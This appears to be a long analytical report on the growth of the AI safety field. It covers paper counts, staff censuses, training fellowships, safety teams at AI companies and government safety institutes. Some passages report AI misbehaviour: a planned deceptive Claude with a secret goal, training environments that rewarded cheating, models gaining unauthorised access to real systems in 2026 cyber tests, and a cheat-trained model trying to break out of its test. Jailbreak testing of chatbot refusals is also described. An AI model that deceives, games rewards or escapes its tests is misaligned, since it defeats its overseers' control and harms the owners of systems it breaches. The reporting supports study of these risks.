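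The narrow definition covers research meant to prevent catastrophe, above all the loss of human control over advanced AI. The best argument for it is that extra effort makes more difference where companies have less reason to do the work themselves. A car maker whose vehicles misread road signs will lose customers and lawsuits, so it will pay engineers to fix the fault whether or not anyone calls the work safety. It can also learn from each accident. Preparing for an AI system that hides its aims brings in far less money, and if such a system took control, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake. If a funder counted both kinds of work together, growth in the first could hide a shortage of people in the second.

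Some AI ethics researchers make the opposite argument about scarce effort. According to Roytburg and Miller, they think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent from work on harms that marginalised groups already suffer. Both camps therefore have a reason to object when the other's papers count as safety research.

Ren and colleagues proposed a boundary that suits neither camp. They would count research as safety only if it improves a model's safety more than its general abilities, because scaling will probably solve the rest. In their results, bias tests qualify and the usual tests for scalable oversight do not, although the narrow camp regards oversight as central and bias as a separate subject. People can check this boundary by measurement, but it is hard to use for counting papers over a decade because a problem can leave the field and return as models change.

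Renaming can distort a count more when the definition of safety research is narrow. A few words about misalignment in the abstract may then be enough to get a paper counted, whereas a broad definition includes a study of noisy images in both 2019 and 2025, whatever it is called. Renaming could therefore distort the conference tracker's count, which showed the steep rise, more than ETO's worldwide figures.

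### How much of the rise renaming could explain

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* excludes papers on fairness, explainability, truthfulness and reliability from its safety class, so relabelling them as safety would not raise its total if the classifier sorts them correctly. Sorting them is harder when they use alignment vocabulary. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists a workshop on "Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems", and a language model could reasonably put a paper from it in either class.

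Within the safety class, the likeliest places for renaming are adversarial robustness and alignment training, with 755 of the 2,328 papers between them. Suppose that all 755 are old work under a new name, and that every one appeared in 2025 or 2026. Those two years had 1,743 safety papers among 24,228 accepted, a share of 7.2%. Without the 755, the share is

(1,743 − 755) / 24,228 ≈ 4.1%

which is still about four times the 1.0% of 2022. Renaming in these two subjects could therefore explain at most half of the rise. The true effect must be smaller, because adversarial robustness was already the tracker's largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, so many of its papers are older.

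That history also makes renaming less likely in adversarial robustness. The classifier already counted such papers from before ChatGPT as safety research, so researchers had no need to rename them. Renaming is more plausible in alignment training. Companies have commercial reasons to use its best-known method, training on human feedback, and scores on benchmarks of what people prefer closely track general ability. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists the method first among examples of teaching models human goals. Another researcher could publish an experiment using the method as a paper on instruction-following.

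Renaming is harder to rule out for interpretability. The subject has 657 papers and borders on the explainability research that the tracker excludes, and Saphra and Wiegreffe saw academics taking it up under pressure from students and funders. If all of those papers were also recent and renamed, the share for 2025 and 2026 would fall to 1.4%, and most of the rise would disappear. They cannot all be recent, though, because interpretability was already the largest subject in 2023. The tracker's data are published, so someone could replace these worst cases with real yearly figures and read a sample of the papers.

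Grants probably explain little of the renaming. Only about one safety paper in six in 2026 had a visible link to a listed safety organisation or funder. Across all years, the tracker lists 120 papers that acknowledged Open Philanthropy and 10 that acknowledged the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer. An academic who adopts the label is more likely to gain students and readers than money, although some may have used it in grant applications that failed.

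Companies have more to gain from the label. Transformer uses "safety-washing" to describe executives who warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then present their own race to build it as the safe option. That claim is about how companies justify their products, and it does not show that any team changed its name while doing the same work. Nobody seems to have counted the product teams or grant programmes that have adopted or dropped the word. The best-known change among government bodies removed it, when the American AI safety institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025.

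## Staff counts at dedicated safety organisations

Counting staff at organisations founded to make AI safe avoids much of the trouble with counting papers, because existing work can be relabelled as safety research more easily in a paper than at such an organisation. However, staff counts leave out any organisations that the people counting have not found.

McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time researchers in 2022, and counted again in September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, which covers governance, forecasting and advocacy. The combined total is nearly three times the 2022 estimate.

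### The 2025 census

McAleese told readers how he had made the count:

1. He looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the mentoring programme, also shared data.
2. He visited the organisations' websites himself.
3. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and what the staff had published, then made what he called an intuitive guess. At non-technical organisations he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.
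4. He noted when each organisation opened or closed and used the dates to reconstruct the field's size in every year since 2010.

The first version had 620 technical FTE at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTE at 45. Measured from the 300 and 100 of 2022, the annual growth rates are

(620/300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 27% for technical work

(489/100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 70% for non-technical work

A reader then noticed that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical list. McAleese's corrected total is 604, which lowers the technical rate to 26%.

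The curves McAleese fitted to his reconstructed history give different rates, mainly because of how he filled in the past. The technical curve is exponential and rises by 21% a year, while a straight line fits the non-technical totals. He assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind, with 30 technical FTE in 2025, also has 30 in 2010. This makes the early field too large and its growth too slow. The reconstruction has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015. A reader who remembered that year would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Starting from 30 raises the average growth rate between 2015 and 2025 from 28% to 35% a year.

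Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. McAleese nevertheless gives a rate of about 30% a year for the non-technical field. That matches the average rate from 10 FTE in 2010 to 489 in 2025, but all 10 are listed at DeepMind, which was founded that year and is very unlikely to have had ten people working on governance.

### Where the extra staff came from

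Both of McAleese's lists name their organisations, so we can match organisations between the two. The ages in the table are based on the founding dates in the 2025 list.

| FTE | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: at named organisations | 197 | 76 |
| 2022: everyone else he counted | 80 | 10 |
| 2025: at organisations on the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| 2025: at organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on that list | 143 | 128 |
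| 2025: at organisations founded since 2023 | 238 | 195 |
| 2025: total | 604 | 489 |

Staff at the technical groups that McAleese knew about in 2022 grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic's count rose from 15 to 40 and Apart Research's from 4 to 30, but Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI switched from technical research to advocacy.

Organisations founded since 2023 employ about 40% of the staff in each column. The largest are Britain's AI Security Institute, with 75 FTE across both columns, and the European AI Office, with 50. Together with their American counterpart, these government bodies account for 135 of the 433 FTE at new organisations, or almost a third. Early workers in the field had predicted that mainstream institutions of this kind would enter it.

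About a quarter of the 2025 staff in each column work at organisations that McAleese could have listed in 2022 but did not, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Ada Lovelace Institute, so counting them as growth is mostly a mistake. Some of these organisations also fit his 2022 definition badly. It covered only work on existential risk, while the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now study AI's effects on society much more broadly.

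We can correct for the missing organisations by assuming that every organisation founded by 2022 already had its 2025 staff. The field would then have had 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTE in 2022, and grown by about 16% and 18% a year. These rates are probably too low, because many of the organisations were smaller in 2022. The plausible range for annual growth is 16% to 26% for technical work and 18% to 70% for non-technical work, so the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical staff is poor evidence of how fast governance work grew.

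The dedicated organisations also concentrate on different subjects from conference papers. METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, all founded in 2023, specialise in evaluations of AI models and have 100 technical FTE between them, or 17% of the total. Papers on dangerous-capability evaluations make up 2.4% of safety papers in the conference tracker. McAleese assigns each organisation a single subject, which exaggerates the concentration, but not by enough to explain the difference. Organisations that specialise in control have only 11 FTE, and those that specialise in agent foundations, the theory of how artificial agents reason, have eight.

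### What readers objected to

The broadest criticism came from a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that McAleese had counted people at self-described AI safety organisations and so left out many academics, including some who work on safety more or less full time. McAleese agreed that his count was a proxy. It would miss someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and divides her time between safety and other work.

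Including academics would almost certainly raise the growth rate. Most of the growth in conference papers on safety came from authors with no visible link to a listed safety organisation or funder, so the number of people McAleese missed has probably grown faster than the number he counted. The same researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. Adding them would probably raise the rate too, because China's output of safety articles, on ETO's broad definition, grew by about 36% a year between 2019 and 2024. McAleese replied that he had listed every organisation he could find and asked for the names of others.

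Some readers thought McAleese's figures for some teams were too low. He gave the Berkeley center 10 FTE, but a researcher there estimated 18. He gave Google DeepMind 30, but a reader believed its safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had judged company teams by their research agendas and publications, and had counted only those working full time on safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that he might be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time. Raising these two figures adds only about one percentage point to annual growth.

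Other figures were too high. McAleese had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge at 25 FTE, but a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The member expected other broad institutes to be overcounted in the same way, and McAleese offered to lower the estimate. If only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now are counted, growth in non-technical staff falls from 70% to about 65% a year.

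Another inconsistency makes technical growth look too slow. McAleese's 2022 total included the 80 people outside any named organisation, but his 2025 list has almost no one of this kind. Even if their number had not changed, adding them to the 2025 total would raise technical growth from 26% to about 32% a year. In reply to the criticism about academics, McAleese said he might add an "other" category.

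One reader pointed out that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers in his 2022 model to more than 100. The reader argued that if each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the latest count must be missing people too, and suggested that the true figure for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese said he had revised the estimate because he had found more organisations and no longer assumed that each one had grown steadily from its founding.

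If a first count always misses the same share of the field, comparing the first counts for 2022 and 2025 gives the correct growth rate, 26%. Comparing a corrected 2022 count with an uncorrected 2025 count gives 16%, which understates growth. But McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time, so his 2025 count probably misses a smaller share, and the true rate for the organisations he covers is probably somewhat below 26%.

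Another reader saw the curves flattening in 2025 and wondered whether growth was levelling off. McAleese thought the curves flattened only because the year had not finished.

None of the corrections shows safety staff clearly growing faster than the rest of AI. One reader estimated that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, partly because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. The comparison is loose because company headcounts include sales and support staff, but it suggests that technical safety organisations have at best grown at the same rate.

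### Larger estimates

Nobody seems to have repeated the census for 2026. Other estimates are rougher and differ mainly in whom they include. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites McAleese's total of 1,100 as a likely undercount, for the reason his readers gave, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and concluded that the people concerned with safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

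In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI and, with great uncertainty, that another 800 or so worked in complementary roles. If the newer figure of "a few thousand" means 3,000 and covers both groups, the field grew 2.5 times, or about 36% a year over three years, which is somewhat faster than McAleese's technical count. Comparing the newer figure with the 400 alone would wrongly suggest that the field had grown sevenfold or more.

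Even by the larger figure, the field is small. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* compares it with the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000 staff, and the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000. McAleese instead compared the field with technical projects that had a definite goal. He estimated, using ChatGPT, that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

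### How people enter

People usually enter technical safety research through a training fellowship, spending a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. MATS, which runs one of the most prestigious, has trained 446 fellows in four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and for summer 2026 it paid each fellow $15,000 for 12 weeks and supplied housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS's *Winter 2026* reports that about 80% of recent applicants received it.

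About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship (MATS, 2026). A language model removed those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. The best 600 or so applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants, and put about 63 others on a waiting list.

MATS must have turned away some good applicants, because applications predict performance badly. According to MATS's summary, what applicants submitted in earlier cohorts explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had no relation to those ratings in three cohorts. The test may still be useful for removing weak applicants, since mentors rate only the people MATS admits, and most of them had already done well on the test.

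Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which shows no sign of falling quality. However, mentors may grade fellows against one another, which would keep the average level even if quality changed. References from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did, so newcomers who already know someone in the field have an advantage.

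Most fellows seem to stay in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. The MATS website gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. Eighty per cent of 446 is about 360, or around half of the increase in McAleese's total between 2022 and 2025. Some of the 360 must work in places he did not count, and others might have entered the field anyway, so MATS's contribution to the growth is smaller than this suggests.

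A late-2025 survey of MATS alumni gives higher but less reliable figures. Among the 123 people who answered, between 83% and 100% of each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS (2026) treats these results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer. The categories also overlap, since 94% of the most recent cohort reported working at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Alumni said MATS had helped them by improving their research skills (32 people), strengthening their résumé (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from their mentor (21).

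MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Summer 2026*. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and three cohorts of 120 would train 360 people a year, compared with 446 in its first four years combined. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced a new track for people who want to found organisations or recruit for the field.

### The shortage of senior staff

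In April 2026, a fellow in another programme, Astra, reviewed about three years of published evidence on hiring in AI safety. The fellow expected all research fellowships together to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times the number of technical staff in McAleese's census. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and several still left places empty. If these estimates are roughly right, the dedicated organisations cannot employ most of the people now training for the field, and many graduates will have to work in companies and universities or leave the field.

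The organisations still struggle to hire, because they lack experienced people to supervise beginners. Hiring managers told a MATS researcher in interviews that they therefore look for juniors who can already work alone. Improvements in AI have made this worse by shifting demand towards senior researchers. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher.

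Ord's argument for recruiting early helps explain the shortage of mentors. The fellowships have multiplied recruits much as he hoped, but opening more programmes cannot quickly produce experienced mentors, whose supply depends on how many people joined the field years ago. Professors who move into safety from other branches of AI could fill the gap faster, though staff counts at dedicated organisations mostly leave them out.

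The evidence on non-research roles is thinner. Operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but very few meet the employer's standard, and an unfilled head of operations post can stop an organisation from growing. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and some of them say they leave good proposals unfunded for lack of time. The reviewer also suspected a shortage of leaders and founders but found no solid data on either. Much of the evidence comes from MATS and a few grantmakers, and the reviewer, who had been in the field for four months, warned that this could bias the picture. The accounts agree that organisations looking for senior staff outside the field mostly have to choose between experienced people who do not share their aims and committed people without the experience.

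## Safety teams inside AI companies

Many graduates of the training fellowships will hope to join an AI company, since the companies have far more money and jobs than the dedicated safety organisations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they have many people working on safety, but none would give a figure when Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked. Anyone who wants to know how these teams have changed since 2022 has to rely on announcements, resignations and outside estimates.

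### OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research. Staff counts don't include computing power, which researchers need to study large models. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year and both leaders left, as Olson recounted in a March 2026 column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to launching products.

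More safety staff then left OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic that month. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety, left in November and later joined a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. In January 2026 Anthropic also hired Andrea Vallone, who had spent three years at OpenAI and had been leading research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. She now reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

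Vallone's move to Anthropic added one person to its team without enlarging the field, so Anthropic's hiring is weak evidence of a surge unless we know where the recruits came from.

OpenAI closed a second team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team existed to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

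The team's work was explaining OpenAI's mission, which is not technical safety research, and nobody on the team lost their job, so its closure is weak evidence of how much safety research OpenAI does. Some headlines still presented the closure as the loss of a safety team, including *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). The end of Superalignment was a much more serious loss because its leaders left the company.

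Çıtak reported that OpenAI was spreading safety and mission work across its research and product groups instead of keeping it in separate teams. The change could help, since an engineer who sits with a product team can fix a fault before launch. But it also leaves fewer people with their own budget and manager when they want to object to a launch, and it makes safety staff harder to count. OpenAI told Olson that its safety teams were large and growing, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

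### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community.

In an early project in 2023, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues on Anthropic's alignment team were planning to build a version of the company's chatbot, Claude, that would deliberately deceive its users. It would have an open goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the usual training with human feedback and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume that it would, according to Vox's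 *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. This kind of research, on "model organisms", is nearly absent from the conference papers.

In 2025 Anthropic named four safety teams: alignment science, interpretability, a "frontier red team" that tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards, which works against misuse. Its safeguards work seems to be growing. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, the company was hiring 32 specialists in July 2026 to stop people from using its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. The head of its safeguards research team, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February, writing that he had seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions.

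Google DeepMind has had less public turmoil. Little is known about its safety staffing beyond McAleese's disputed figure of 30 technical safety staff. The company told Olson only that safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team across the company contributed to it.

The non-technical list in McAleese's census, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese said he would add more companies. Until he does, the census understates how many people work on AI governance at AI companies.

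### Olson's count

Because the companies would not help, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to make an estimate. Its software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which had more than 11,000 employees between them:

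373 / 11,000 ≈ 3.4%

The percentage often given alongside the count is not in Olson's column. It comes from second-hand summaries such as Mentat, an anonymous website, and is slightly too high because the four companies had more than 11,000 employees. Olson gave a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. Mentat adds about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind, but it is unclear where those figures come from.

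Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who align models with human values, keep models secure or try to prevent chatbots from causing psychosis in users. It also tried to identify safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The fellows and bug bounty participants don't really belong in a count of full-time staff.

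The count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes, since many engineers who work on safety do not mention it on LinkedIn. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work. xAI did not reply.

Safety staff would be a small minority even if Glass.ai missed many of them. If it found only half, they make up about 7% of employees. They would make up 20%, the share of computing power that OpenAI once promised to safety, if Glass.ai had found only one in six.

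Olson saw the low share, and the companies' refusal to correct it, as signs that safety might not be the priority they claim. She also pointed out that one person wrote most of Claude's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines. But another of her examples suggests that headcount is a poor guide to results. About a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize.

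### What counts as a safety job

McAleese put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40 in September 2025. Six months later, Glass.ai put the figure at 119, using a broader definition that included security. The team may have grown in between, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap.

Anthropic's own plans draw the boundary more widely still. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has goals in four areas:

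- Security, which means preventing anyone from stealing or sabotaging the company's models.
- Safeguards, which means preventing dangerous uses of them.
- Alignment, which means ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own.
- Policy, which means proposing ways for governments to manage the risks.

Many of these goals need staff from many departments. Early workers in the field focused mainly on alignment. Security is harder to classify as safety work. An engineer who protects a model's files from thieves may prevent a catastrophe, but banks and other companies with something valuable to steal employ similar engineers. Blocking fraud is even closer to ordinary industry work, such as content moderation at a social network.

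The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each. Companies were to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and count each person only under their main team. Full answers would solve much of the difficulty of counting safety staff. Anthropic named four teams, added "and more", and gave no numbers.

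Even with complete answers, the survey would miss people who work on safety for part of the year. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the reinforcement learning environments in which it trains its models for about a month, because some environments rewarded cheating. Teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the system, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back only after fixing them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the people who made the repairs presumably count as ordinary engineers, although the faults they fixed are among those that alignment researchers worry about most.

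Publication counts don't reliably show what share of staff works on safety either. A commenter on *How much of AI labs research is safety* pointed out that none of the companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, so safety can make up a far larger share of their papers than of their staff.

AI agents have made headcounts even less informative. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a report by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The report found that by August 2026 agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees directing them, and 19 times as many in the research organisations. If these figures are right, a researcher in 2026 directs far more work than one did in 2022, and the number of safety staff is a poor measure of how much safety work gets done. Measuring that would also require knowing what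 share of the agents' time goes to safety.

### Growing teams in faster-growing companies

Anthropic's safety staff have multiplied but now make up a much smaller share of the company. Anthropic had around 40 people when it raised money in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. It had about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, who took the figure from the company's share prospectus.

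We estimate that Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, the date of McAleese's second count. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on the year before, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2025, which include the last quarter of 2024, was probably between $2.6 billion and $3 billion, and revenue per employee for that year was $1.4 million.

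| Anthropic | 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | about 40 | about 2,000 |
| Technical safety staff, by McAleese's count | 15 | 40 |
| Safety staff as a share of employees | 38% | 2% |

Anthropic's technical safety staff grew by a factor of 2.7 while the company grew by a factor of 50. To keep its 2022 share of 38%, Anthropic would have needed about 750 technical safety staff in 2025. The 38% is a rough estimate because McAleese made his first count five months after Anthropic gave its headcount, and the company was probably hiring quickly. Even if it had already doubled to 80 people by then, the share would have been 19%, still many times higher than in 2025.

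Glass.ai's broader count gives a different level but the same trend. Anthropic must have had between 2,000 and 5,300 employees in March 2026, so its 119 safety staff were between 2% and 6% of the total.

A falling share of employees working on safety does not by itself show that Anthropic prioritized making its models more capable over making them safe. A company with 40 people and no product needs few salespeople. The Anthropic Institute found that technical staff of all kinds fell from 61% to 56% of employees in about a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If those shares apply to total staff of 2,000 and 5,300, the number of technical staff still rose from about 1,200 to 3,000. Safety staff as a share of technical staff is a fairer measure, and was about 3% in 2025 (40 of 1,200).

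The safety share in 2022 also depends on who counts as a safety worker. Most of the other 25 people at Anthropic had come from the AI safety community and had joined a company founded to make AI safer. Many of them might have said that everyone there worked on safety. The company made much the same claim when it told Olson that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, but the claim is harder to accept for a company of several thousand people.

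### Meta, xAI and Zhipu

There seems to be no comparable estimate for Meta or any Chinese developer. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic a C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

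These grades are for practices such as testing models and publishing safety plans, so a small, well-organised team could earn a better grade than a large team whose managers ignore it. Meta's improvement may reflect more staff, better documents or both. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Shah expected developers to hold back a system with a serious fault, but a safety team can do less to make that happen once its employer has dropped such a commitment.

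Companies' willingness to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey is a poor guide to their grades on its AI Safety Index. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, completed the survey for the July 2025 edition. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. A year later, Anthropic came first and xAI failed. Participation did improve after July 2025. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the edition that followed took part.

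### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute reported that AI models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. If companies respond to failures as Shah predicted, we should see them move people to work on the problem.

Anthropic appeared to do so when ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported at the end of August that the company was seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. But by Anthropic's own account, the move came in early April, months before the disclosures. The company had decided that its defences were not keeping up, because its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-equipped thieves and its staff were using AI agents on a scale its existing controls could not handle.

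About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first stage of building a language model) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. So most of the engineers had probably gone back before the company reported its incidents on 30 July.

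It was still a large effort. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they put in about 38 person-years, nearly as much as the 40 people in McAleese's count do in a year. A count based on LinkedIn profiles would miss all of it, because people do not change their job titles for a temporary assignment. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, such as cutting the number of accounts with access to the model files and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters. These measures make it harder for a thief to take a model or for a model to get out, but they do not make the model behave better. They also did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, which happened in a testing environment run by another company.

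In response to the incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks and paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also built software that detects and stops attempts by models to escape from a test. The company did not announce a second transfer of staff in its August account.

Its researchers did look for a cause. They trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to others. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. Shah had hoped for this kind of research into what produces the behaviour as well as how to block it. But Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, which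 stayed in use longer than they should have.

Some safety staff left during the autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches, resigned. Robinson said that companies were not nearly careful enough and blamed their culture more than any particular rule. The blogger thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the company had felt forced to make the dismissals. These departures are few compared with the hundreds of people in Olson's count, but losing the person who leads the safety reports matters more than a headcount shows.

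Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That day, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human involvement. Nolan reported that several former employees and others familiar with the company thought it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic told her that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. She also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If researchers who hold that view leave or refuse to join, a company can still fill its safety teams with people who worry less about catastrophe, and the difference would not appear in its headcount.

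## Government AI safety institutes

AI companies will not say how many people they have working on safety, but government safety bodies leave better records because governments have to account for their spending. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, and by early 2025 at least eight other governments had opened one or announced plans to. If early AI safety workers were right that governments would take up the problem, these institutes' records should show it.

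### How the British institute works

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the new AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, later reported that the responsible department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived in June. In November, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's job was to test advanced models, do its own safety research, and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate companies or certify any model as safe.

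The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot kept refusing, they turned to a custom algorithm. This kind of test measures a model's safeguards. Other tests measure what a model could do without them, such as break into a computer network. The government needs both results because weak safeguards matter little if the model can't do anything dangerous.

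The UK institute tries to test models before their public release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint results from pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Companies give this early access voluntarily.

In December 2025 the institute reported that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a single trick that defeats one model's refusals across a whole subject, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

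| Date | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | £100 million promised to the taskforce |
| June 2023 | 1 | |
| Spring 2024 | over 30 | |
| June 2025 | | £240 million in the government's multi-year spending plan |
| June 2026 | over 100 | |
| November 2026 | | about $80 million a year |

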